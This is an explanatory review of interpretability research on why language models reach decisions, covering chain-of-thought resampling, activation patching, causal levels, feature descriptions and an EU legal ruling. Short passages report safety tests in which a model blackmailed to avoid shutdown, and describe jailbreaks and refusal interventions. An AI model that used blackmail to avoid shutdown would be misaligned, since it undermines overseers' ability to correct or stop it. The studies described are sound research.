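Their study of job applications is closer to the loan case. Qwen3-8B answered yes or no on whether to interview a candidate, on eight prompts where its answers varied from run to run (46% yes on average). They generated 500 chains of thought for each résumé and version of the candidate's name, resumed each chain once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences to estimate how far each group moved the chance of a yes. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified accounted for much of the drop in that chance. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a no 99% of the time but, like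 the last token in the invented example, had almost no effect of its own, because the text above it had already determined the outcome.

The same data link the model's standing tendency to the course of its reasoning. Changing only the name on a résumé, from a stereotypically White male one to a stereotypically Black female one, affected which remarks the model made about it. Macar and colleagues estimate that on average 77.5% of the name's effect on the verdict came through those remarks, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. They found a similar effect when they gave a model a hint about a test question, then pasted its reasoning, which never mentioned the hint, into a prompt without the hint. As they pasted in more of the reasoning, the model gave the hinted answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual. In such cases, there may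 be no single sentence at which the model decided.

Regeneration has the advantage that the model writes the replacement text itself. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences to discourage blackmail, the effect was close to zero, but sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced in context cut blackmail by up to 100%. This difference affects how to interpret the results of *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026), which corrupts one step of a chain of thought and lets the model continue. Models tend to ignore the corrupted step on easy tasks and follow it on hard ones. On easy tasks, they could be ignoring some of the corrupted steps because they detect errors they would never have made.

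Regeneration does not show how a sentence has its effect inside the network. Bogdan and colleagues began to study this by finding attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. The attention a sentence received from these heads correlated only weakly (0.22) with its measured effect on later sentences.

### When the answer is settled

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), Scalena, Candussio and colleagues report that a model usually goes from no clear answer to its final one within a single sentence, often long before it stops reasoning. They cut chains of thought short after each sentence and forced an answer. Gemma 4 settled on its final answer after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. On competition mathematics, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered a fifth of the numbers up to that point, and in 95% when they altered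 numbers after it.

They call the later reasoning epiphenomenal, meaning it has no influence on the answer. That is a little strong, since altering half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs. Their method also forces the model to answer, so it locates the point at which the model can state its answer. The step that made this answer likely may have come earlier, as sentence 13 did in the binary problem. They also kept only chains in which reasoning had substantially raised the model's confidence, so the figures don't describe questions that a model could answer straight away.

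Some decisions seem to precede the model's reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from activations whether a model would call a software tool. Using activations from before the first token of reasoning, the probes scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Steering the model by adding or subtracting the corresponding direction at full strength reversed the choice in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and task. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music, but with steering it produced a justification for setting the volume to 100 and did so.

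*Why2Speak* (2026) reports the opposite for a model trained to reason about whether to intervene. Probes predicted the model's decision only slightly better than was possible from the text alone until the end of the reasoning, when their score rose to 0.976. In a mode without reasoning, probes could predict the decision from the start.

Sampling limits what researchers can infer about a decision from early activations. Runs on the same prompt have the same activations until the model samples its first token, so a probe applied before then must make the same prediction for all of them. The probe can still score well across many prompts if, for most of them, one decision is much more likely than the other. For the applicant with a 60% chance of rejection, it could at most detect that rejection is more likely.

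### The objection that models decide nothing

Some philosophers would reject the word "decision" in all these uses. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a responsible agent must be able to commit itself to an action and regard it as its own, which requires mental states that mean something to the agent itself. A transformer maps text to probabilities, and sampling from them doesn't make it such an agent, because "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". Keshet applies the same argument to chains of thought, since the same process produces them. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues from decision theory that a model that recommends Lisbon over Barcelona is not weighing the objectives the traveller cares about, so treating it as a decision-maker without qualification is a mistake.

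Even if both objections are correct, the loan applicant can still ask why the model rejected the application. A "decision" can simply mean an output that a system produced when it could have produced another. In the invented example, the model produced a rejection although approval had a probability of about 0.4. That rejection can be explained by the application, the weights, the text the model generated along the way and the random draw. Keshet's example of something without a mind is a thermometer that reads 22°C, and one can also ask why it reads 22 and not 19. Keshet accepts that people can judge a model's outputs as correct or appropriate, and assigns responsibility for them to designers, deployers and users. If a bank is responsible for its model's rejections, it has more reason to find out what produces them.

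The thin definition excludes some questions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to have an object in mind. When the player gives up, the model names an object that fits its earlier answers, but it generates that object on the spot and might name a different one on another run. The question of why it chose that object at the start of the game has no true answer, because it hadn't chosen one. The question "Why had the model decided to reject this applicant before it wrote anything?" also has no true answer if 40% of the runs from that point would have ended in approval.

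## What an explanation of a decision has to supply

A rejected loan applicant who asks why could get several true answers, such as "Your debts are too large for your income" or a diagram of the attention heads that raised the probability of "reject". Philosophers of science disagree about what makes such an answer an explanation. Some want a mechanism, while others want to know what would have changed the outcome, or why it occurred instead of a particular alternative.

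### Mechanisms

The best-known account of mechanisms, given by Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, is based on examples from biology. On their account, the parts and activities of a mechanism must produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one, and explaining a phenomenon means describing how its mechanism produced it. One of their examples is the rise in a nerve cell's voltage. The inside of a resting cell is at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside. When a rise in voltage spreads along the cell, it repels a positively charged, corkscrew-shaped part of a protein in the membrane. The corkscrew turns and opens a pore, and positively charged sodium ions flow in. The explanation would have a gap if nobody could say what leads from one stage to the next.

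Machamer and colleagues insist that an explanation describe activities as well as parts. They point out that penicillin's activity, rather than penicillin itself, cures pneumonia. Likewise, a list of the heads and neurons that matter for a rejection explains it only if we can also say what each does with the information in the application. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed testing whether a part belongs to a mechanism by checking that changing the part changes the behaviour and that changing the behaviour changes what the part does. A head would pass this test if ablating it made rejection less likely and if its output changed when the model switched to another task.

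On this account, a description can stop at whatever level researchers in a field find unproblematic. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and leave out the quantum physics of chemical bonds. A researcher could similarly stop at attention heads and leave out the multiplications inside them. Scientists also tend to describe a type of mechanism in the abstract and fill in the details for each case. Explaining one rejection would then mean describing how the model generally compares debts with income and adding this applicant's figures. Such an explanation has implications for other applicants, because a mechanism works mostly the same way under the same conditions. But the account sets no definite standard for an explanation to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes that its supporters have generally avoided giving necessary and sufficient conditions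 for something to be a mechanism.

### Interventions and contrasts

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward argued that an explanation should answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) summarises the idea of causation behind this: X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything else in the system stays fixed. Including probability is useful for language models because debts can then count as a cause of a rejection if smaller debts would have cut the chance of rejection from 60% to 20%, even if they would not have turned the rejection into an approval.

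On Woodward's account, an explanation of a decision does not always need to identify a circuit or examine the model's internals. A bank can edit the application, run the model again and tell the applicant which changes would have led to approval. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, accept that such methods matter a great deal to people affected by algorithms. Intervening on activations is still useful because it lets researchers answer further what-if questions, such as whether the model would have rejected the applicant if it had represented the debts but not the postcode.

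Peter Lipton argued that someone who asks "why P?" usually means "why P rather than Q?", and that the answer must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. For example, most people with syphilis never develop paresis, a late complication of the disease. But if Jones had syphilis and Smith did not, syphilis explains why Jones rather than Smith developed paresis. Tim Miller brought this work to computer scientists in a 2019 review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. He reported that research in philosophy and psychology shows that people ask contrastive questions and expect one or two causes selected from the many that contributed.

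The applicant might want to know why the model rejected her application rather than approving it, why it didn't ask for another payslip instead, or why it rejected her but not a colleague on the same salary. These questions can have different answers. An attention head that finds the debt figure in the text is part of the mechanism, but if it works the same way for both applicants, it doesn't explain why their outcomes differed, whereas a missed payment might. Randomness is the only reason two runs on the same application can differ. But if she had a 60% chance of rejection and her colleague had a 5% chance, the difference in those chances must come from the two applications and what the model does with them.

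A badly chosen contrast can hide a cause. If the model treats everyone from one district harshly, comparing two applicants from that district will not reveal the district's effect.

### Valid explanations and good ones

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field's explanations by four conditions: they must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers only the neural network, not the surrounding system, which includes the sampling rule, any tools and any other models. It can explain why the network gave "high" a probability of 0.6, but not how a chain of thought, sampled over many tokens, led to a rejection. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the field's focus on models as a historical accident, and they expect model-level explanations to be insufficient for some complex systems.

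An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. For example, someone might say that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which then pushed the pen. This explanation gives a causal sequence, but it is not ontic because there is no aether. Similarly, if a feature labelled "financial risk" were an artefact of the sparse autoencoder that produced it, an explanation in which this feature raised the probability of "reject" would not be ontic.

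A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect. This excludes correlations, such as predicting ice cream sales from shark attacks when hot weather probably causes both. It also excludes explanations by purpose ("the bank's model exists to limit losses") and by general law alone. "All metals expand when heated" omits the mechanism, which is that the metal's atoms vibrate more and their average spacing increases. Finally, a falsifiable explanation makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

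Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over some set of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts match the model's activations at each layer. Suppose the model rejects applicants because they have missed payments, and in a test set these are exactly the applicants whose debts exceed 40% of income. The rule "reject if debts exceed 40% of income" is then behaviourally faithful on that test set, but it gives the wrong reason for each rejection.

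These conditions do not always settle which explanation to accept. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and produced explanations of the same model that seem valid but contradict each other. To help researchers choose in such cases, it lists virtues from the philosophy of science. Here $E$ is the explanation, $x$ the observed data and $B$ the background theory.

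| Virtue | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probability of the data given the explanation, $P(x \mid E)$ |
| Descriptiveness and co-explanation | The parts of (log) accuracy that come from taking observations singly and from linking them |
| Precision | How narrowly the explanation limits what to expect |
| Power and unification | The same division into single and linked observations, applied to precision |
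| Prior | How plausible the explanation is beforehand, $P(E \mid B)$ |
| Consistency | Freedom from contradiction |
| Simplicity | Few entities, a short description, or a short program that generates the explanation |
| Fruitfulness | Success on data that were not available when someone devised the explanation |
| Falsifiability | Clear predictions that could fail |
| Being hard to vary | Small edits make the explanation worse |
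| Lawfulness | Appeal to general principles about neural networks |

Co-explanation is the least familiar of these. For observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it equals

$$\log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)} .$$

Suppose that, under an explanation, the same debt limit applies to two applicants with equal debts, and there is a 50% chance that the limit is below those debts. Each applicant then has a 0.5 probability of being rejected, and the probability that both are rejected is also 0.5. If the rejections were independent, that joint probability would be 0.25, so the explanation scores $\ln(0.5/0.25) = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for linking the two cases.

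An explanation $E$ of data $x$ is hard to vary if it sits at a local maximum of $\log P(x \mid E) - k(E)$, where $k$ measures complexity. If the model approves an indebted nurse, a researcher can always rescue "it rejects people with high debts" by adding "except nurses". Each such exception increases $k(E)$, which the formula subtracts. The result depends on how one measures complexity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure.

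They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. In their assessment, circuit studies do well on accuracy and falsifiability but poorly on unification, because researchers mostly examine one circuit at a time. Induction heads are a partial exception, since models seem to reuse them for many tasks.

The virtues are supposed to make an explanation more likely to be true, but it is doubtful that simplicity does. A network could reach a decision by adding up hundreds of small influences, and a short explanation that roughly fits would then be false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves accept that models sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb.

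### Explaining the whole system

Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should explain how a trained system works as a whole. They call the usual practice "divide and conquer", in which people pick a method to suit each situation, such as ranking inputs by their influence on an output. They agree that this can explain particular outputs, but argue that it doesn't show how the system's learned parts work together, so it gives little basis for predicting what the system will do with unfamiliar inputs. Testing can't provide that basis either, because there are far too many possible inputs to try.

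Their best example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the image would show where the mistake came from, but not why CLIP relied on the writing rather than the fruit. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This made the mistake easy to explain and let them predict similar ones with other labels.

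The example supports a weaker conclusion than Kästner and Crook's. A single fact about CLIP's organisation was enough to explain the mistake, and the rest of the model could stay unexplained. If explaining one decision required an account of the whole system, nobody would yet have explained any decision of a large language model. The success that Kästner and Crook discuss at length, the curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1, covers one ability in five early layers. It is still impressive, because a few English sentences can describe a mechanism with more than 50,000 parameters. In response to worries about scale, they argue that patterns recur within a network and that an explanation need not describe every parameter. That seems right, but it also means that an explanation can leave out much of the system. They do establish that an explanation of one decision is better if it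 identifies something the model does in other cases too.

### Every weight and every multiplication

Suppose the bank gives the rejected applicant a true and complete causal record of the decision, consisting of every weight in its model, every number the model computed, and the random draws that picked the tokens. For a model with 175 billion weights, like GPT-3, the record would include roughly 175 billion multiplications for each token. Someone who checked one per second would need about 5,500 years per token.

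Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the record of a network's computation on one input the "straightforward explanation". They note that it amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output. It meets all four of their conditions for a valid explanation, but they don't consider it a good one. Although it is accurate, precise and consistent, it compresses nothing and treats each input separately. It is also easy to vary, because a small change to a single weight usually makes no difference to the model's performance.

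They add that the record makes no new predictions. This is true of the numbers from a single run, but the applicant also has the weights, so she could find out how the model would respond to any application. She could also change an activation and rerun the rest of the computation. If an explanation only had to answer what-if questions, she would have the best one possible. But she would get each answer by running the model, which the bank could already do before anyone asked for an explanation.

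One could argue that the record does explain the rejection and that the reader is at fault for being unable to take it in. A much smaller model helps to test this. Suppose a bank multiplies an applicant's years in her job by 4, subtracts 3 for each missed payment, and approves anyone with at least 10 points. An applicant with four years and three missed payments gets 16 − 9 = 7 points. The complete record is an excellent explanation of this rejection, and it also shows that she would have been approved with one fewer missed payment. So completeness is not the problem with the larger record.

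If the bank removed the labels and gave her only "4 × 4 − 3 × 3 = 7, which is less than 10", the calculation would be just as short, but she could no longer tell which facts about her it used. The record of a large model lacks such labels for nearly all of its numbers, and would be too long to follow even if it had them. It also doesn't show which numbers mattered to the verdict. If the bank ran the model on a second application that differed in one early figure and got a different verdict, almost every activation after that figure would change at least slightly. The two records would contain all of these differences, but wouldn't show which of them changed the verdict.

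Millière and Buckner write that a complete mathematical description of a language model would, on its own, be "useless" as a genuine explanation of its behaviour in specific contexts. This is fair as a claim about the description alone, but researchers find circuits by studying the weights and activations it contains, so it is better seen as data from which they might construct an explanation.

A method called compact proofs gives one way to measure how much an explanation improves on the raw record. Researchers use the explanation to prove that a model reaches at least a certain accuracy over a set of inputs. Running the model on every input would give the exact accuracy, but would take an enormous amount of computation. A good explanation allows a much shorter proof of a figure nearly as high. Gross and colleagues (2024) found that more faithful explanations gave better proofs, although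 nobody yet knows how to make the method work on much larger models. The comparison also requires many inputs. For a single application, running the model once is already a short proof, so a short explanation is an advantage only if it also covers other cases.

### What the law requires

European judges have considered a similar question in the case of CK, an Austrian woman who wanted a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which did not fit the refusal.

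A court-appointed expert in Vienna proposed that CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that EU data protection law gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, so that they can challenge the decision. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It added that telling a person how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough.

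A bank could therefore not meet its duty by listing every multiplication the model performed, but it might meet it with a counterfactual explanation that doesn't describe a circuit. The word "actually" also rules out a clear but false explanation. A bank that used a language model would find this requirement difficult to meet, because the reasons a model writes down can omit what influenced it, as in the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues. Evidence from inside the model could help the bank check a short explanation before giving it to the applicant, even if she never saw that evidence.

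The ruling settles what a company owes to the person affected, which may be less than an engineer needs to prevent the next mistake.

### From a circuit to an explanation

Researchers who present a circuit as the explanation of a decision seldom spell out the steps in between. Once they have fixed the decision and the alternative to compare it with, the argument runs as follows:

1. The model really used the circuit in this decision.
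2. The circuit covers enough of the computation that led to the decision.
3. No rival explanation fits the evidence equally well.
4. People can describe the circuit's parts in terms that answer the question asked.
5. Therefore, the circuit explains the decision.

In the loan example, the claim of use would fail if some heads were active when the model wrote that the debts were "high", but ablating them did not change the probability of "high" from 0.6. The claim of coverage would fail if the circuit explained only the final token, after the earlier text had already made rejection almost certain. How much an explanation has to supply depends on its purpose. An applicant who wants to know what to change before reapplying needs less than an engineer who has to guarantee that the model ignores religion.

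Rival explanations are a problem mainly when they would give the applicant different answers, and some philosophers hold that one event can have several correct explanations that serve different purposes. An explanation can meet every other requirement and still fail the one about terms, because part of the circuit might respond to a pattern for which people have no concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such patterns "alien concepts" if people could never understand them. They conjecture that few or none are vital to what models do, but leave the arguments for this to future work. A complete record of weights and multiplications also fails the requirement about terms. The model used all of it and it omits nothing, but it is not in terms that answer the applicant's question. Someone who wants the model's reasons, in the sense in which a loan officer has reasons, sets an even harder standard.

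## Reading a model's activations and showing what they cause

Using a circuit to explain a decision assumes that the model used that circuit to make the decision. Reading activations can show that information is present, but to show that the model used it, researchers have to change something and see whether the output changes.

### Probes, ablation and activation patching

To make a probe, a researcher runs a model on texts with known labels, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and records the activation $a$ at one layer for each text. She then fits a simple classifier, often

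$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a+b)}},$$

choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $\hat p$ is high for positive reviews and low for negative ones. Finally, she measures its accuracy on reviews that she kept out of the fitting. The model runs normally throughout. A good score therefore shows that an outside classifier can read sentiment from that layer, but not that the model's own later layers do so.

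Ablating a part of a model, by setting its output to zero or to its average, tests whether the model depends on that part. If the answer changes, the model probably depends on it, although zeros can also change the answer by disrupting later layers that don't normally receive them. If the answer stays the same, the model may still have used the part, because other parts can compensate for its loss. McGrath and colleagues (2023) named this compensation the hydra effect.

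Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in a controlled way. Suppose one loan application mentions five missed payments and another is identical except that it mentions none. The researcher runs the model on the first ("clean") prompt and stores the output of one attention head. She then runs it on the second ("corrupted") prompt, overwrites that head's output with the stored one, and lets the later layers compute the rest. She measures the logit of "reject" minus the logit of "approve". Say this difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.0 in the patched run (all invented figures). Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives the usual formula for the share of the behaviour that the patch restores:

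$$\frac{g_{\text{patch}} - g_{\text{corr}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corr}}} = \frac{2.0-(-1.0)}{3.0-(-1.0)} = 75\%.$$

A second head might also restore 75% of the difference by itself, so the percentage isn't the first head's share of the total effect. The percentage also depends on the measure. If "reject" and "approve" are the only options, the same three runs give rejection probabilities of 95%, 27% and 88%, and by that measure the patch restores about 90% of the difference.

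Researchers can patch anything from a whole layer to a single neuron or, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes, a subspace of the activations. In each case, the copied value may not fit the prompt it is copied into. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends combining patching with ablation, tests on new prompts and control patches of unrelated states. If patching an unrelated head restored 70% of the original behavior, restoring 75% by patching the head under study would be little evidence that this head matters.

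An effect measured by patching may also depend on what the rest of the model is doing. Suppose patching a head moves the logit difference by 0.5. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether it would still do so after an earlier head had changed. Patching one head at a time generally can't settle this, because it omits runs in which the researcher sets both heads. Let $y(A,B)$ be the logit difference when the earlier head outputs $A$ and the later one outputs $B$, and let $A'$ and $B'$ be replacement outputs. The quantity

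$$[\,y(A',B')-y(A',B)\,]-[\,y(A,B')-y(A,B)\,]$$

is zero if the later head's effect carries over. Kadu and colleagues measured it for two types of head in GPT-2 small that help the model pick the right name in a sentence. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size, and a replication on 24 new prompts also found small changes. That is reassuring about this pair, though they call the result exploratory and have not resolved how it compares with control heads.

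### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. The first is whether two things go together (association), the second is what happens when someone changes one of them (intervention), and the third is what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different (counterfactual). Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply these levels to interpretability and argue that evidence from one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. Their main example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

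Let $h$ be the activations at some layer, and let $y$ be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies. At the level of association, the researcher asks whether

$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y),$$

meaning that knowing $h$ changes how likely a refusal is. Suppose the model refuses 30% of all prompts but 90% of those that produce a certain pattern in $h$. The researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable from this layer. She can't conclude that the model represents refusal there, or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might have detected a mention of weapons, which then separately caused both the pattern and the refusal.

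At the level of intervention, she replaces the activations with a chosen value $\tilde h$, which Pearl writes with the word "do", and compares

$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h)) \quad\text{with}\quad p(y).$$

If refusals rise from 30% to 80%, she can say that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions she tested. Changes elsewhere might do the same, so she can't say that she has found *the* mechanism of refusal. She also can't say that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

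The counterfactual level concerns one event. Someone has jailbroken the model with the prompt $x_0$, which produced activations $h_0$ and a harmful answer $y_0$. The researcher looks for a value $\tilde h$ such that

$$y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0) = 1,$$

where the left side stands for the output that $x_0$ would have produced if $h$ had been $\tilde h$. If she finds one, she can say that this change would have caused a refusal in this forward pass. She can't extend the conclusion to other prompts without further evidence.

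Why a model made a particular decision is a question of this third kind, and averages can't answer it. Suppose a model that always picks its most probable token refuses 80 of 100 prompts, but only 50 after a researcher ablates a certain head. The ablation might have turned 30 refusals into answers, or it might have turned 40 refusals into answers and 10 answers into refusals. The researcher can't tell from the totals alone whether a given refusal depended on the head.

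Published papers often imply a higher level of evidence than they have. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 185 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them, and found that 53.5% could be read as stronger than the evidence, or 47% on a more cautious count. In a typical case, researchers patched some activations and then wrote of "the circuit". Language models classified the claims, with some human checks, and agreed with each other only moderately. Many interpretability researchers also write "encodes" when they only mean "is decodable from", so the study is evidence of loose wording rather than false findings. A separate paper also titled *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) audited ten papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims.

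### Rerunning one decision

Joshi and colleagues write that counterfactual claims about models "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". They describe a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have written if its layer 5 activation had been the one produced by "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps. The first, abduction, infers the background conditions from what actually happened. The second makes the hypothetical change, and the third works out its consequences under those same background conditions. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching performs only the second step, because researchers lack a model of how the hidden variables interact.

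In medicine, this would be a serious obstacle. If a patient takes a drug and recovers, nobody can return her to her earlier state and withhold the drug, and her doctors don't know everything that affected the outcome. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) notes that researchers can often only bound the probability that one thing caused another, because the evidence does not determine the background conditions.

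A single forward pass doesn't have this problem. Asiaee points out that a network contains no randomness, so a fixed prompt and a fixed intervention always produce the same activations and output. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses the same kind of causal model, in which the outside variables determine all the others. A researcher who has the prompt and the weights therefore doesn't have to infer anything. She can run "The Eiffel Tower is in" again, copy in the activation from the Colosseum prompt and let the network compute the output. If the model now writes "Rome", it would also have written "Rome" in the original run with that activation copied in. Rounding can differ slightly between runs on shared hardware, but she can control for that.

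Joshi and colleagues partly concede this. They list patching for one specific prompt as a third-level method in the instructions for their study of wording, and they leave open when patching amounts to a true counterfactual. "Largely unverifiable" is too strong a description for raw activations in one forward pass.

An investigator usually wants to know something like whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, rather than what would have happened if several thousand numbers had been different. To find out, she has to show which change in the numbers amounts to recognising harm. The Colosseum activation may contain information about ancient arenas and Italy as well as a location, so getting the answer "Rome" after patching it in wouldn't show that layer 5 represents location. The patched state might also be one that the model never reaches by itself.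 *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) avoids this last problem by changing the input and running it through the unchanged network, but other activations then change too.

Sampling makes it harder to work out what a model's whole answer would have been after an intervention. The invented loan model called an applicant's debts "high" rather than "manageable" with probability 0.6. Suppose that ablating a head cuts this to 0.2. The software draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and writes "high" if $u$ is below the probability of that word. If $u$ was 0.3, the model wrote "high" but would have written "manageable" without the head. If $u$ was 0.1, it would have written "high" either way. A bank that stored $u$ can check which word the model would have written. Without $u$, a bank that sees the answer "high" knows only that $u$ was below 0.6, so the chance that the model would still have written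 "high" is $0.2/0.6$, or one in three.

With three or more possible words, the answer also depends on how the software turns random numbers into words. Once one word changes, the model draws every later word from different probabilities. For a long response, the best available answer is therefore often a probability, estimated by making the change and sampling many continuations.

### Two features for "green"

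Researchers usually describe a feature by the texts on which it is most active and the output tokens it directly promotes. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner show how such descriptions can mislead. They asked a model for the colour of grass and, using a cross-layer transcoder (a relative of the sparse autoencoder), found two features that were active on the same token of the prompt. Both features were in the middle layers, were most active on code that mentioned green, and promoted tokens related to green. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect on the answer.

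The feature that had no effect on the answer "Green" feeds later features that deal with hex codes, which web designers use to specify colours. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, inhibiting this feature changed the answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue. So the model does use the feature, but apparently not to name the colour of grass. Someone who cited it to explain the answer "Green" would have been wrong, even though their observations were correct.

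Goel and colleagues then tested whether a feature's connections to later features help to predict its effects. They ranked these connections with a measure called TWERA, which takes into account how often two features are active together. They assembled ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, inhibiting only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be the one that changed the answer. To cancel out any effect of order, they placed the correct feature in each position of the list twice. If the correct feature ranked $r$ out of $n$, the score was $(r-1)/(n-1)$, so 0 is perfect and random ranking would average 0.5.

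| Information about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its connections to later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did little better than chance with the standard descriptions. The connections helped, but it was often wrong even with all the information. These results come from only ten groups, and Anthropic asks readers to treat them like a colleague's preliminary experiments. The features in each group were chosen because they looked alike, so the scores don't show how often standard descriptions mislead in general.

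The same problem came up in a safety test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The researchers found several similar-looking features related to desperation, but only one of them led the model to blackmail when strengthened. An auditor choosing among them by description could easily have monitored the wrong one.

### Readable thoughts that make no difference

Latent reasoning models do some of their reasoning in internal vectors, called latent thoughts, instead of in text. Before answering, they produce a few of these vectors and feed each one back in as input for the next step. Earlier researchers thought they could see how two of these models reason. On graph problems, which require following links from one item to another, the latent thoughts of a model called Coconut seemed to hold several possible paths and gradually narrow them down to the right one,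 like a breadth-first search. On arithmetic problems, the latent thoughts of a model called CODI seemed to contain intermediate results, like a scratchpad.

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained Coconut and CODI models from GPT-2 small and compared them with control models. One control went through the same stages of training as Coconut but used learned filler tokens in place of the vectors that Coconut feeds back. It showed the same search pattern on graph problems, and on arithmetic its filler positions matched correct intermediate results more often than CODI's thoughts did. Another control kept the feedback but mixed up the stages of training, and its search pattern ran in the opposite direction. The pattern therefore isn't good evidence that feeding thoughts back produces a search.

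They also removed the thoughts and measured how many problems each model still solved.

| Model | Graph problems | Without thoughts | Arithmetic | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Filler-token control | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Mixed-stage control | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

Coconut's supposed search made almost no difference to its accuracy on graph problems. Without its thoughts, Coconut lost most of its accuracy on arithmetic, while the mixed-stage control became more accurate without its own. The control's thoughts therefore affected its answers, but on balance made them worse.

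Removing Coconut's thoughts can't rule out that it normally uses them on graph problems and switches to another method when they are missing. Aswal and colleagues therefore tried patching, copying activations from a run on one problem into a run on a problem with a different answer. On graph problems, copying the thoughts restored none of the original behaviour, while copying the activations at the prompt's tokens restored much of it. On arithmetic, copying all the thoughts together restored the most for Coconut and CODI. Both tests indicate that Coconut relies on its thoughts for arithmetic but hardly at all for graph problems.

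Aswal and colleagues nevertheless argue against simply dividing thoughts into used and unused. On graph problems, they found directions within Coconut's thoughts that, when strongly amplified, changed its answers more often than random directions did. They amplified these directions up to a hundredfold, so the result shows that the thoughts can affect answers under extreme conditions, but it is weak evidence that they contributed to Coconut's normal answers. The models were also small, used only six thoughts, and learned each task separately, so larger latent reasoning models may behave differently.

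### Findings in untrained networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis of the time. The analysis identified parts of the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The neuroscientists had tested a great many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

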